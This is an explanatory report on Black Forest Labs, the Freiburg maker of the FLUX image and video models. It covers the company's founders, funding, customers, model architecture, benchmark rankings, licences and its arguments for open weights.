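# Black Forest Labs and Germany's generative image model startups

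## The company's origins, owners and customers

Black Forest Labs is an artificial intelligence company in Freiburg, in south-west Germany, that develops models for generating and editing images. Ten researchers founded it in 2024. Several of them had helped create Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from 2022 onwards. The company's models are called FLUX. A user types a description, or supplies pictures with an instruction, and the model returns a new image.

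In July 2026 the company expanded beyond still images. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) presents a model that learns from images, video and audio together, and a version made with the startup mimic robotics controls robots in Audi's car production. The latest release, FLUX 3.1 Image, came out on 3 December 2026. According to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), it generates or edits an image in about three seconds. The company markets it to buyers who need images in bulk, such as online shops and film studios.

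How much control a customer has over a FLUX model depends on who holds its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model without its maker. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, even if the licence restricts their use or the maker doesn't disclose the training data. With an API, the model stays on the provider's servers and customers send requests to it, so the provider can filter both the requests and the results. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples to change what it produces, for instance so that it draws one firm's products correctly. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computing power and produces a small add-on file, which others can download and use with the original model.

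In October 2026, Black Forest Labs announced a small open-weight model, with one version meant for fine-tuning and another for speed (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). Larger customers can also license FLUX weights under contract, fine-tune them on their own material and run the result on their own machines.

### From Heidelberg to Freiburg

The technology began in CompVis, a computer vision group at Heidelberg University led by the computer scientist Björn Ommer, who moved with the group to LMU Munich in 2021. *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, a profile by Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI, traces the founders' path through the group. Robin Rombach, now chief executive, studied physics in Heidelberg from 2013 to 2020 and then started a doctorate in the group. Andreas Blattmann came to it from mechanical engineering in Karlsruhe.

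In 2022 Rombach, Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Ommer published *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Their method generates a compressed version of an image and then turns it into pixels, which saves a great deal of computing. The university group's stated aim was to make training possible with limited computational resources. The first four later founded Black Forest Labs, while Ommer stayed at the university.

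Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, applied the method on a scale the group could not have paid for itself. The group contributed the method, the code and most of the researchers, and Stability AI, a London company, paid for the computing time. Runway, an American maker of AI video tools, employed Esser and took part in the work. The training pictures came through LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg that had compiled billions of links to captioned images on the web. In a job advertisement, Black Forest Labs calls itself "the team behind Latent Diffusion, Stable Diffusion, and FLUX". That is a fair description of the individuals, but latent diffusion came out of a publicly funded group, and Stable Diffusion also depended on Stability AI and LAION.

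Rombach then joined Stability AI and, according to GTAI, took part of the team with him. The founders list Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, and Stable Video Diffusion among the work from their earlier jobs. heise online's launch report, *Black Forest Labs*, dates the team's departure to the beginning of 2024, while The Decoder's *Former Stable Diffusion developers launch Flux, a new image model challenging Midjourney* puts it in spring. The new company appeared in public a few months later, on 1 August 2024, with finished models.

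GTAI lists the ten founders as Rombach, Blattmann, Esser, Lorenz, Axel Sauer, Tim Dockhorn, Sumith Kulal, Jonas Müller, Frederic Boesel and Harry Saini. Several had already worked together in Ommer's group and later at Nvidia and Stability AI.

### Investors and revenue

At its launch, Black Forest Labs (2024) announced a $31 million seed round, the first formal funding a startup raises. The Californian venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, joined by General Catalyst, MätchVC and several individuals. One of them, the former Hollywood agent Michael Ovitz, also joined the company's advisory board.

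The next round, a Series A also led by Andreessen Horowitz, stayed out of the news for more than a year, until Black Forest Labs (2025) disclosed it when announcing its Series B on 1 December 2025. Nvidia took part in the Series A, together with European funds such as Creandum, Earlybird and Northzone. The announcement gave no amount for that round, but it put the company's total funding at more than $450 million, including $300 million from the Series B and $31 million from the seed round, which leaves roughly $120 million or a little more for the Series A. According to GTAI, Rombach told Handelsblatt that the founders had kept quiet to concentrate on building the company.

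The Series B valued the company at $3.25 billion after the investment. If the investors bought only new shares, together they received about 9 per cent of the company. Salesforce Ventures and Anjney Midha's firm, AMP, led the round. Midha already knew the founders well. As a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, he had interviewed three of them for the firm's podcast *The Researcher to Founder Journey, and the Power of Open Models* (2024).

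These figures come from the company's announcement. Sifted's *German AI startup Black Forest Labs raises $300m Series B* (2025) and other press reports repeated them without independent confirmation, though a company would have little to gain from misstating a round with so many named investors. The company seems not to have raised a later round. In October 2026, Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) still gave the total as more than $450 million and the Series B as the latest valuation.

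Much less is public about what the company earns. Lazarus (2026), in *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe’s most valuable*, a report for Fortune, quotes Rombach's estimate that roughly half the business comes from products billed by usage and half from enterprise licences, but the company would not give her revenue figures. Blattmann called the free models "a very good way of extending a funnel". Developers download a model and get used to it, and a large company that wants to put it into production then has to buy a commercial licence.

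The only revenue figure comes from outside the company. *Black Forest Labs*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, estimates annualised revenue of $96 million as of August 2025. Annualised revenue projects a short period's revenue over a whole year, so the company may well have earned less than that in 2025. If the estimate is about right, investors expecting growth valued the company at some 34 times annualised revenue four months later.

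### Customers and partners

*Laying the Foundations for Visual Intelligence* (2025), the blog post Black Forest Labs published with its Series B, lists Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft as partners building on its models. Most people who use FLUX probably do so inside other companies' software, often without knowing it. Elon Musk's xAI used FLUX in Grok for a few months in 2024, and the French AI company Mistral built it into its chatbot in November of that year. Adobe added a FLUX editing model to a test version of Photoshop in September 2025. Move the Needle cites a Black Forest Labs case study reporting that FLUX had generated more than 51 million images on Envato, a marketplace for design material, about a quarter of all the images generated there.

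German customers tend to want a model tailored to their brand. Deutsche Telekom's *Picture book cooperation* describes a model that the company is developing with Black Forest Labs for its marketing, which needs, for example, to render the Telekom logo correctly. The publisher Hubert Burda Media agreed in January 2025 to use FLUX in producing its content. GTAI also mentions a partnership with Mercedes-Benz on AI models for the carmaker's marketing.

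Adobe, Canva and Deutsche Telekom are shareholders as well as customers, having invested in funding rounds up to December 2025. Their use of FLUX is evidence that the models are good enough for commercial products, but their praise is less reliable than that of a customer with no stake.

The company's largest known contract by far is with Meta, though neither company has confirmed its price. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay $140 Million to Use Black Forest Labs AI* (2025), which carried the original Bloomberg report of 9 September 2025, put the payments at $35 million in the first year and $105 million in the second. The figures came from one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Both companies declined to comment. Black Forest Labs has since listed Meta among its partners, which supports the existence of a deal but does not show its size.

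If the report is correct, the company depends heavily on Meta. Sacra, which repeats the $140 million as fact, values all the company's contracts at about $300 million, so Meta would account for nearly half. The second-year payment alone would exceed Sacra's estimate of the company's annualised revenue in August 2025. Rombach told Lazarus that he did not want to be too dependent on capital markets. Dependence on Meta would be a different risk, perhaps a more immediate one, because Meta has the means to train its own image models.

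The company has also courted the film industry, with less success. When the director Martin Scorsese became an adviser in June 2026, creative professionals protested, as did the Art Directors Guild, the American union whose members include production designers, illustrators and storyboard artists. The guild's objection is understandable because Black Forest Labs advertises FLUX 3.1 Image to studios as a way to produce concept art, storyboards and key art in near real time, which is work that guild members do for a living.

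### How German the company is

German officials like to present Black Forest Labs as a national success. GTAI's *German Start-Up Joins AI Elite* calls it Germany's most valuable AI enterprise, which is true only if one leaves out the Munich defence company Helsing. The agency's longer profile presents the company as an example of "what AI excellence can look like in the heart of Europe". GTAI has an incentive to describe the company this way because its job is to attract foreign business to Germany. Still, the description has some basis, since the founders trained at German universities, the main laboratory is in Freiburg, and the company recruits from universities across Europe.

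Black Forest Labs Inc. is a Delaware corporation. In August 2024, heise online reported that the company's legal notice gave an address in Wilmington. The article placed the town in North Carolina, but Wilmington, Delaware, where many American companies register, seems more likely. Black Forest Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2026) gives an address in San Francisco for the corporation and one in Freiburg for BFL GmbH, a German limited company. The GmbH is responsible for the personal data of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, and the corporation for everyone else's.

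Developers in the European Union sign with the GmbH under Black Forest Labs' *EU Developer Terms of Service* (2026), while the general *Developer Terms of Service* (2025) are with the American corporation. Delaware law governs the *Website and FLUX Terms of Service* (2026). Three of the founders, Rombach, Blattmann and Sauer, manage the GmbH, according to Black Forest Labs' *Imprint (Impressum)*, a legal notice required by German law.

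A German GmbH must file a list of its shareholders with the commercial register, but Delaware does not require a public list, so the division of shares between founders and investors is not public. The lead investors of all three rounds are American. European funds and Singapore's state investor, Temasek, hold smaller stakes.

Staff are also moving to the United States. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Rombach described a laboratory of 90 people "built on both sides of the Atlantic" (Black Forest Labs, *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation*, 2026). By August, according to German public radio, the company had about 100 employees, 30 of whom worked in San Francisco, with another 30 to follow. The job advertisement quoted above, which was for a commercial lawyer, places most of the company's deal volume in the United States. The founders have declined to say which data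 centres they use, so where the company trains its models is unknown.

"We are not like an exotic, southern-German local AI company," Rombach said in an interview that GTAI quotes. He favors Freiburg because, he says, a team in the Black Forest can concentrate, while companies in Silicon Valley keep bidding for one another's staff. The company has so far kept its research base in Germany and gone to America for capital and much of its business.

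### Other German developers

Few other German firms train generative image models. In December 2022 Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company better known for language models, published M-VADER, an image generator that accepts any mixture of text and pictures as its prompt. It did not become a product on the scale of FLUX. In Munich, SpAItial trains models that generate three-dimensional scenes from text or a photograph. Matthias Nießner, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, co-founded it, and Earlybird, one of the investors in Black Forest Labs, led its $13 million seed round in 2025. SpAItial is the German company most similar to Black Forest Labs, because it also has a university group behind it and aims to build a general model, but it works on a different problem and has far less money.

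Other startups, such as Graswald AI in Hanover, build on someone else's models. Black Forest Labs' *Fashion production enters its next generation* (2026) announced on 2 December 2026 that the two companies had made TEXTUR 1, a product based on FLUX that shows a fashion brand's clothes on AI-generated fashion models. A firm like Graswald can know its trade very well without paying to train a large model from scratch, but it depends on its supplier's prices and licence terms. Black Forest Labs has no obvious rival among German companies that train general image generators and sell them internationally.

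## How the FLUX models work and how they rank

Like the earlier Stable Diffusion, FLUX models work on a compressed version of the image. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of the design. It is the technical report on an editing model that Black Forest Labs released in May 2025, and it also covers FLUX.1, the August 2024 text-to-image model on which the editing model is based.

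### Compressing the image

A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels consists of 3,145,728 numbers, three for each pixel. A separate network, the autoencoder, first learns to pack images into fewer numbers and unpack them again. The packed form is the latent space. FLUX.1's autoencoder stores 16 numbers, or channels, at each latent position, and in the code that Black Forest Labs published it shrinks each side of the image eightfold. The image becomes 128 × 128 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, a twelfth of the original. The model then joins each two-by-two block of latent positions into one token, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens for the image. Tokens are the units that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, works on.

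Packing loses some detail, which matters most for small lettering and distant faces. Batifol and colleagues packed and unpacked 4,096 photographs and measured how closely the results matched the originals. FLUX.1's autoencoder scored 31.1 decibels and one from Stable Diffusion scored 25.0, so FLUX.1's had roughly a quarter of the squared error per pixel. The researchers credit heavier training and the 16 channels in FLUX.1's autoencoder. Stable Diffusion's had four channels, so FLUX.1 has to generate four times as many latent numbers for an image of the same size.

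### From noise to image

FLUX learns to generate through flow matching. Each training example starts with the latent form of a real image, x, and an equally large set of random numbers, ε. The training program picks a value t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between, it moves along a straight line, and its velocity, the rate at which it changes as t grows, is always ε − x. The transformer receives the mixture, the value of t, the text prompt c and, for editing, a reference image y. It has to predict the velocity. Training adjusts the weights to make the average squared error as small as possible:

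L = E ‖v(z, t, y, c) − (ε − x)‖²

Here v is the network's prediction, and E stands for the average over training images, random noise and values of t.

To generate an image, the program starts from noise at t = 1, has the network predict the velocity, and takes a small step in the opposite direction, towards t = 0. It repeats this until no noise remains. Suppose one latent number starts at −1 and should be 2 in the finished image. The velocity is −1 − 2 = −3, and subtracting it from −1 gives 2 in a single step.

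In practice one step isn't enough, because the same noise could lead to any image that fits the prompt. The squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average of all the possibilities, and the average of many different cats is a blur. After a small step, the mixture contains a hint of one particular cat, so the next prediction can be more specific.

FLUX.1's transformer has 12 billion parameters, or weights. In its first blocks, text tokens and image tokens pass through separate weights and exchange information through attention, in which each token draws on all the others. The next 38 blocks process text and image tokens as one sequence. The model then discards the text tokens, and the autoencoder decodes the image tokens into pixels.

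### Editing with a reference image

FLUX.1 Kontext adds editing with a small change to this design. The autoencoder turns the reference image into tokens, and the model appends them to the tokens of the image it is generating. Tokens of the new image have positions (0, h, w), where h and w are the vertical and horizontal coordinates, and tokens of the first reference image have positions (1, h, w). Each image therefore keeps its own layout, and attention can copy a face or a logo from the reference image to the new one.

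Batifol and colleagues started from a finished FLUX.1 model and trained it on millions of examples, each with a reference image, an instruction and the desired result. Without a reference image, the model omits the tokens for it and works from text alone. In early experiments, placing the two images in one sequence worked better than stacking them channel by channel. It also allows the images to differ in size, but it requires more computation. A reference image of 1024 by 1024 pixels doubles the image tokens to 8,192 and quadruples the number of token pairs that attention compares.

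This often removes the need for customers to fine-tune a model. A shop can supply a photograph of its handbag with each request instead of training a LoRA on dozens of them. But the method has limits. When told to move a coffee to the left, Kontext added milk foam and didn't move the mug. Images could also show visible damage after six successive edits. Mask-based editing in FLUX 3.1 Image partly addresses this. According to Black Forest Labs, the user brushes over the area to change, and everything outside it stays intact.

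### Cutting the number of steps

Batifol and colleagues report that a flow matching model normally needs 50 to 250 network evaluations per image, which is slow and expensive for a company serving millions of requests. Distillation reduces that number by training a model to imitate the slower one. For Kontext [pro], the version behind the API, the company used adversarial distillation, in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones and the image model is trained to produce images it can't distinguish. Blurred averages are easy to detect, so the image model has to produce a sharp image in few steps. Kontext generates a 1024 by 1024 pixel image in three to five seconds.

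The downloadable Kontext [dev] uses a different kind of distillation. Image generators usually run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. Kontext [dev] was trained to produce the combined result in one run per step.

FLUX 3 Image Klein, the small model from October 2026, has a base version that takes 50 steps and a distilled version that takes 16. In measurements by Nvidia that Black Forest Labs published, the fastest times on a GB300 data-centre chip were 1.7 seconds for the base version and 0.55 seconds for the distilled one. That is about a threefold speed-up, as expected from the step counts. On an RTX 4070, a graphics card for home computers, the distilled version took 8.9 seconds. Distillation can also introduce visual artefacts, which Batifol and colleagues list among Kontext's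 limitations.

### From FLUX.2 to FLUX 3

FLUX.2, released in November 2025, uses the same basic method with a larger model. Its transformer has 32 billion parameters, and a vision-language model from Mistral, trained on both text and pictures, interprets the prompt. The launch report *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models* also says that it accepts up to ten reference images and produces four-megapixel output, about four times the pixels of the example above.

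FLUX 3 (July 2026) changed the training method by building on Self-Flow. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, by Chefer, Esser and colleagues, introduced Self-Flow in March 2026. In plain flow matching, every token of an image carries the same amount of noise, and the network can often remove it by comparing neighbouring tokens, without learning what the picture shows. Earlier researchers addressed this by training the model's internal features to resemble those of a separate image-recognition network. Chefer and colleagues found that stronger recognition networks made the generated images worse. In video, two of the three outside networks they tried gave worse results than plain flow matching.

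Self-Flow trains a model without an outside network. For each training example, the program draws two noise levels and applies one to a random share of the tokens, at most half, and the other to the rest. The model being trained, called the student, receives this mixture. A teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's, receives the same example with all tokens at the lower noise level. The student learns to predict the velocity, as before, and to reproduce the teacher's internal features. To reproduce them, it must infer what the noisier tokens contain from the cleaner ones, even when they are far apart. The total loss is the flow matching loss plus a weighted term for the mismatch between the student's and teacher's features.

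Self-Flow's measured gain over plain flow matching was largest for images and smallest for audio. Chefer and colleagues trained models of about 625 million parameters with each method and compared them by Fréchet distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated material differ from those of real material. The distance fell from 4.08 to 3.61 for images (12 per cent), from 50.95 to 47.81 for video (6 per cent) and from 148.9 to 145.6 for audio (2 per cent). An earlier method that also needed no outside network had already achieved much of the image improvement, reaching 3.70. The paper's headline speed-up of 2.8 times is measured in training steps and is relative to REPA, the leading method that uses an outside network. Each step takes more computation with Self-Flow because the teacher also has to process the example.

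FLUX 3 applies Self-Flow on a far larger scale and, according to Black Forest Labs, can generate up to 20 seconds of video with sound in one go. The published experiments are good evidence that the method helps, but they used much smaller models, so they can't show how much of FLUX 3's quality comes from Self-Flow rather than from additional data and computing.

FLUX 3 Image Klein is a model with 5.6 billion parameters trained the same way, and it is small enough to run on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The company said December's FLUX 3.1 Image generates images faster and gives finer control over edits. Developers can choose between a fast mode at 1.5 cents per one-megapixel image and a quality mode at 3 cents.

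### Robots at Audi

A model that predicts video has to learn something about how objects move when a hand pushes or grips them. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025) argue in *mimic-video* that robot control systems often lack this knowledge because they start from models trained on still images and text, and have to learn all movement from expensive robot demonstrations. Their alternative, developed at mimic robotics, attaches a small network to a video model to translate its internal features into movements.

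FLUX-mimic applies this idea to FLUX 3. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* reports that video accounted for over 95 per cent of FLUX 3's training compute, and that the training data included hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects. The company also tried training the main model to predict actions directly. Human ratings of the model's videos fell by up to 10 per cent at first but recovered after 3,500 training steps, which suggests that one model can learn to generate video and predict actions without a lasting loss of video quality. The robot version processes camera input in less than 80 milliseconds, and the complete system reacts in 101 milliseconds.

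At Audi, the robots have sorted parts into trays, fitted electronic control units into tight holders and handled seals and cables, which are too soft for conventional automation. Christoph Schneider of the Audi Production Lab praised the results and said that Audi "has been testing and deploying FLUX-mimic". The trade publication Robotics 24/7's *mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic, bringing frontier Video-Action Models to Audi factory floor* describes the companies as still exploring how much such models can cut deployment time and engineering effort. The work is probably closer to a pilot than to routine production. Black Forest Labs gives success rates from 20 autonomous trials per model, but no figures for output or breakdowns over a working shift. If each trial simply succeeds or fails, 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate between about 70 and 97 per cent.

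### The company's own comparisons

Most comparisons between image generators are based on votes. A person looks at two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and a formula turns these votes into an Elo rating for each model. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Black Forest Labs has used such tests since its first release. DeepLearning.AI's article *Out of the Black Forest* reports that about 800 people compared FLUX.1's images with those of competitors for its launch. The pro version scored 1060 for visual quality, and Stable Diffusion 3 Ultra scored 1031. With that modest lead of 29 points, FLUX.1 pro would win about 54 per cent of direct comparisons between the two. Ideogram ranked first for rendering text.

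In October 2026 the company reported that FLUX 3 Image Klein scored 91 points higher in text-to-image generation than its larger predecessor, FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. By the formula, judges would prefer the new model's image 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.2275)), or about 63 per cent, of the time. For editing, the gain was 70 points, which gives about 60 per cent. These results come from internal tests. The accompanying speed comparison favours the new model because the company timed it on its own servers but timed the others from the customer's end, which adds network delays.

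The FLUX 3 video test used ten-second clips with sound, generated from text at 720p. Judges preferred FLUX 3 to Luma Ray 3.2 in 93 per cent of comparisons, to Runway Gen-4.5 in 77 per cent and to Kling v3 Pro in 60 per cent. Against the strongest competitors, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash, the figure was 52 per cent. In its account of the test, the company called the results preliminary and didn't give the number of votes. It would take about 2,400 votes to distinguish 52 per cent from an even split at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so FLUX 3 may have tied with those two.

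### The public rankings

Arena (formerly LMArena) and the testing firm Artificial Analysis run similar contests on their public websites, but developers don't choose the opponents. *Image Generators in the Arena* explains that Artificial Analysis has the general public judge the pairings. Visitors to both sites vote without knowing which model made which image.

FLUX.1 [pro] and [dev] took first and second place on Artificial Analysis soon after their release in August 2024. By 16 December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had the company's best model in fourth place, behind one from OpenAI and two from Google. FLUX.2 [max] was fifth in February 2026, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). Then a wave of new models arrived. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, in a version with models released up to September 2026 but not yet FLUX 3, shows how far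 the company had slipped:

| Model | Released | Elo rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 1195 ± 9 | 1 |
| FLUX.2 [flex] | November 2025 | 1027 ± 9 | 22 |
| FLUX.2 [max] | December 2025 | 1021 ± 8 | 26 |
| FLUX.2 [pro] | November 2025 | 1002 ± 8 | 40 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | January 2026 | 941 ± 8 | 79 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [max] | May 2025 | 934 ± 9 | 83 |
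| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | 890 ± 8 | 102 |

FLUX.2 [flex] would win about 69 per cent of comparisons with FLUX.1 [pro], but only 28 per cent with OpenAI's leading model. Black Forest Labs' models have improved a good deal, but its competitors' models have improved faster. Exact ranks mean little in the middle of the list, where scores are so close that FLUX.2 [flex] could place anywhere from 18th to 31st within the margin of error.

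The old model scores 941 on the same list. Adding the 91 points by which Klein beat it in the company's internal test gives Klein a rough score of 1032, about level with Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 at 1035, which Klein also beat in that test. Points from separate tests don't transfer exactly, but Klein's lead among open-weight models is probably narrow.

FLUX 3.1 Image seems to have regained some ground. Black Forest Labs says it ranks 14 places above FLUX 3 Image in third-party Elo rankings and ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.1. The company doesn't give FLUX 3 Image's rank, so the new model's exact position is unclear. The earlier Nano Banana 2 was sixth in the September list with 1124 points. If Nano Banana 2.1 is at least as good, FLUX 3.1 Image is now well ahead of every FLUX.2 model. Its rank could still change, since the model is only two days old and ratings settle as votes accumulate.

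Ratings from different dates are also hard to compare. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis list gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 a score of 1339, while the September version gives it 1171, evidently because the scale shifted. On Arena, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered in 11th place with 1296 points in late November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The leader in February had 1248, but part of the difference may come from a similar shift.

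### What the votes miss

Voters choose which of two images they like better at a glance. Batifol and colleagues argue that asking only "which image do you prefer?" favours a recognisable AI look, with oversaturated colours, a large central subject and a blurred background, which they call "bakeyness". When they asked separately about prompt following, beauty, realism and lettering, different models came out ahead. Recraft's images were attractive but followed prompts less closely, while the opposite was true of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. Black Forest Labs has an interest in this argument, since other measures help a company whose models trail in general votes, but the separate results do show that a single score can hide real differences between models.

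Text-to-image rankings also leave out editing, which is central to what the company sells. Black Forest Labs built a test for Kontext with 1,026 tasks based on 108 images. Its models came first in local edits, text changes and keeping characters recognisable, and second in whole-image edits and copying a style. The company ran the test itself, but promised to publish the tasks and outputs so that others could check them.

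Voters also don't see the models' prices. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's leading model at about $211 per thousand images, seven times the price of FLUX 3.1 Image in quality mode. For an online shop with a large catalogue, that price difference may matter more than a better chance of winning a vote.

Professional users seem to choose models by task. Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, reports tests in which 13 production professionals compared leading models for Everypixel, which itself offers image generation. They favoured GPT Image 2 for precise commercial work and FLUX.2 [pro] for detailed finishing. They recommended FLUX.2 [klein], whose larger version stood 79th in the public ranking, for quickly exploring ideas.

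## What the licences and disclosures say about openness

Anyone can download FLUX.2 [klein], but the higher-ranked FLUX.2 [max] has no free download. Black Forest Labs has released both free and closed models in every generation so far. The table draws on the company's announcements, its index of models for AI agents, and *FLUX.2*, its page for that generation's code. A dash means these sources give no figure or licence.

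| Model | Released | Parameters | Free download | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | August 2024 | 12 billion | yes | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | 12 billion | yes | non-commercial |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | – | no | API |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | October 2024 | – | no | API |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [pro], [max] | May 2025 | – | no | API |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | June 2025 | 12 billion | yes | non-commercial |
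| FLUX.2 [pro], [flex] | November 2025 | – | no | API |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 32 billion | yes | non-commercial |
| FLUX.2 [max] | December 2025 | – | no | API |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | January 2026 | 4 billion | yes | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | January 2026 | 9 billion | yes | non-commercial |
| FLUX 3 Video | August 2026 | – | no | API |
| FLUX 3 Image | October 2026 | – | no | API |
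| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | 5.6 billion | yes | FLUX Kommunity License |
| FLUX 3 Action (for robots and games) | by November 2026 | 7 billion | yes | – |
| FLUX 3 Max | by November 2026 | – | no | only through the hosting service fal |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | December 2026 | – | no | API |

The releases have become somewhat less open. In 2024 the company released a 12-billion-parameter image model under Apache 2.0, and in 2025 it released a 32-billion-parameter one free for non-commercial use. The largest free image model of the FLUX 3 generation has 5.6 billion parameters, and the video model is not available as a free download. When FLUX 3 Image came out on 2 October 2026, gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) reported that open weights were expected within a few weeks. The release of Klein two weeks later probably met that expectation.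 The company's index lists no free weights for the full FLUX 3 Image, and FLUX 3.1 Image is available only through the API or a paid licence.

Despite its smaller size, Klein scored higher in the company's internal tests than FLUX.2 [pro], which customers could use only through an API. If those tests are right, people can now download a better model than many customers were paying for a year ago.

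### What users may do

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 [schnell], and later FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use, change, share and sell these models without paying or asking permission, provided they pass on the licence text and mark their changes. The company's help page *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026) describes the 4B model as "fully open, no restrictions". Commercial users of the 9B version have to buy a licence.

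The non-commercial licence is much narrower. Under Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, individuals may use the model for research, study and hobbies, companies may test it outside production, and charities may use it for charitable work. None of them may earn money, directly or indirectly, from the model or its output. The same limits apply to fine-tuned versions, so someone who trains a LoRA on FLUX.1 [dev] may share it but not sell it.

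The FLUX.1 [dev] licence is unclear about whether users may sell the images they generate. One clause lets them use their images for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless another clause forbids it. But the licence also bans commercial use of "any data produced by" the model, and its definition of non-commercial use excludes people who earn money from the output. If an illustrator ran the model at home and sold a print, the illustrator could cite the first clause and Black Forest Labs could cite the other two. The Apache-licensed models are safer for selling images, as is the API, whose price per image includes commercial rights.

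Black Forest Labs can end the non-commercial licence for FLUX.1 [dev] at any time by giving notice. A user also loses it automatically if they sue anyone claiming that the model infringes their rights. A photographer would therefore have to stop using the model on the day they sued anyone claiming that it infringes their rights in their pictures.

Black Forest Labs has since revised this licence. The *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which came with FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, covers the [dev] models of every generation and still limits free use to non-commercial, non-production purposes.

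Black Forest Labs' June 2025 developer terms let API customers own the images they generate but bar them from training other AI models on those images or passing them off as human work. A customer who builds an app must impose equally protective terms on its own users and cut off anyone who breaks them. Black Forest Labs reserves the right to screen requests and images but accepts no duty to do so.

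Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to every FLUX model and to modified versions. It bans sexual images of children, and sexual depictions of real people without their verified, documented consent. It also bans political campaigning, military use, surveillance, and removing watermarks or C2PA credentials, the signed data in a file that records where an image came from. The policy doesn't require anyone to install filters.

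The company can enforce these rules on its own servers, but it usually can't see what people do with downloaded weights. It is also legally unclear whether the rules apply to the Apache models, because Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict use and a separate policy may not bind someone who has agreed only to that licence.

### The licence on FLUX 3 Image Klein

FLUX 3 Image Klein has its own licence, the FLUX Kommunity License. Black Forest Labs named the licence in the release announcement but did not explain who may use the model commercially, what the licence forbids or whether users must run filters.

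Black Forest Labs sells commercial licences for "FLUX open weights like FLUX 3 Image Klein", so at least some businesses have to pay to use them. The company's usage policy covers all FLUX models, so its bans apply to these models too.

A firm can build and sell a product with FLUX.2 [klein] 4B without ever paying Black Forest Labs, under a licence that most software lawyers already know. Klein is newer and probably better, but the firm may need a contract before it can launch a product that uses it.

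### From free download to paid contract

The sales funnel that Blattmann described works because most of the free licences don't cover commercial use. A developer can download Klein's base version, train a LoRA on some product photographs and try the result on a home graphics card. ComfyUI and Diffusers, two widely used tools for running image models, supported Klein at launch, so a trial takes little effort.

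To use the result commercially, the developer's employer can pay for the API, where Klein costs from 0.9 cents for an image of about one megapixel. At that price, a million images a month would cost about $9,000. The employer can also pay to run the weights on its own machines. Black Forest Labs sells this option online under its *Self-Serve Dev License*, but asks anyone planning more than a million images a month to contact its sales team. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* apply to European customers and also let them create and host modified versions.

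The largest buyers license weights that Black Forest Labs doesn't give away, and its engineers help them with fine-tuning. By that point a customer may have put months of work into FLUX, which makes switching to a competitor expensive.

Apache models earn no licence fees, but they make developers familiar with FLUX. That may be why the company has reserved Apache 2.0 for models built for speed or small machines. The model names *schnell* and *klein* are German for "fast" and "small".

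### The case for openness

Rombach made the political argument for openness to heads of government at the G7 summit in June 2026. According to Black Forest Labs' published text, he told them that open technology lets businesses build their own AI systems "rather than renting them from a handful of companies". He said it was also vital for transparency, competition and strategic independence. He cited as a precedent the openly published paper that introduced the transformer.

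Rombach acknowledged the main objection to open models, which is that people can misuse or modify them to produce illegal and deeply harmful material, and a developer can hardly withdraw a model after releasing it. He proposed better safeguards, together with safety tools, evaluation standards and targeted regulation from governments. To support the case for safeguards, he cited the company's own test results. He warned that "a climate of fear around open technology" would leave the world dependent on a few firms.

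In September he added that nobody could effectively supervise such an important technology if only a few companies controlled it, according to the Taiwanese news service SUN MEDIA (2026), which cited the Kuwait Times.

The argument about renting applies best to the Apache-licensed models. A business that builds a product on FLUX.2 [dev] needs a licence from Black Forest Labs, so it still depends on a supplier, though it can keep its data in-house and adapt the model. Most customers have to rent access to Black Forest Labs' most capable models, as they do from OpenAI or Google.

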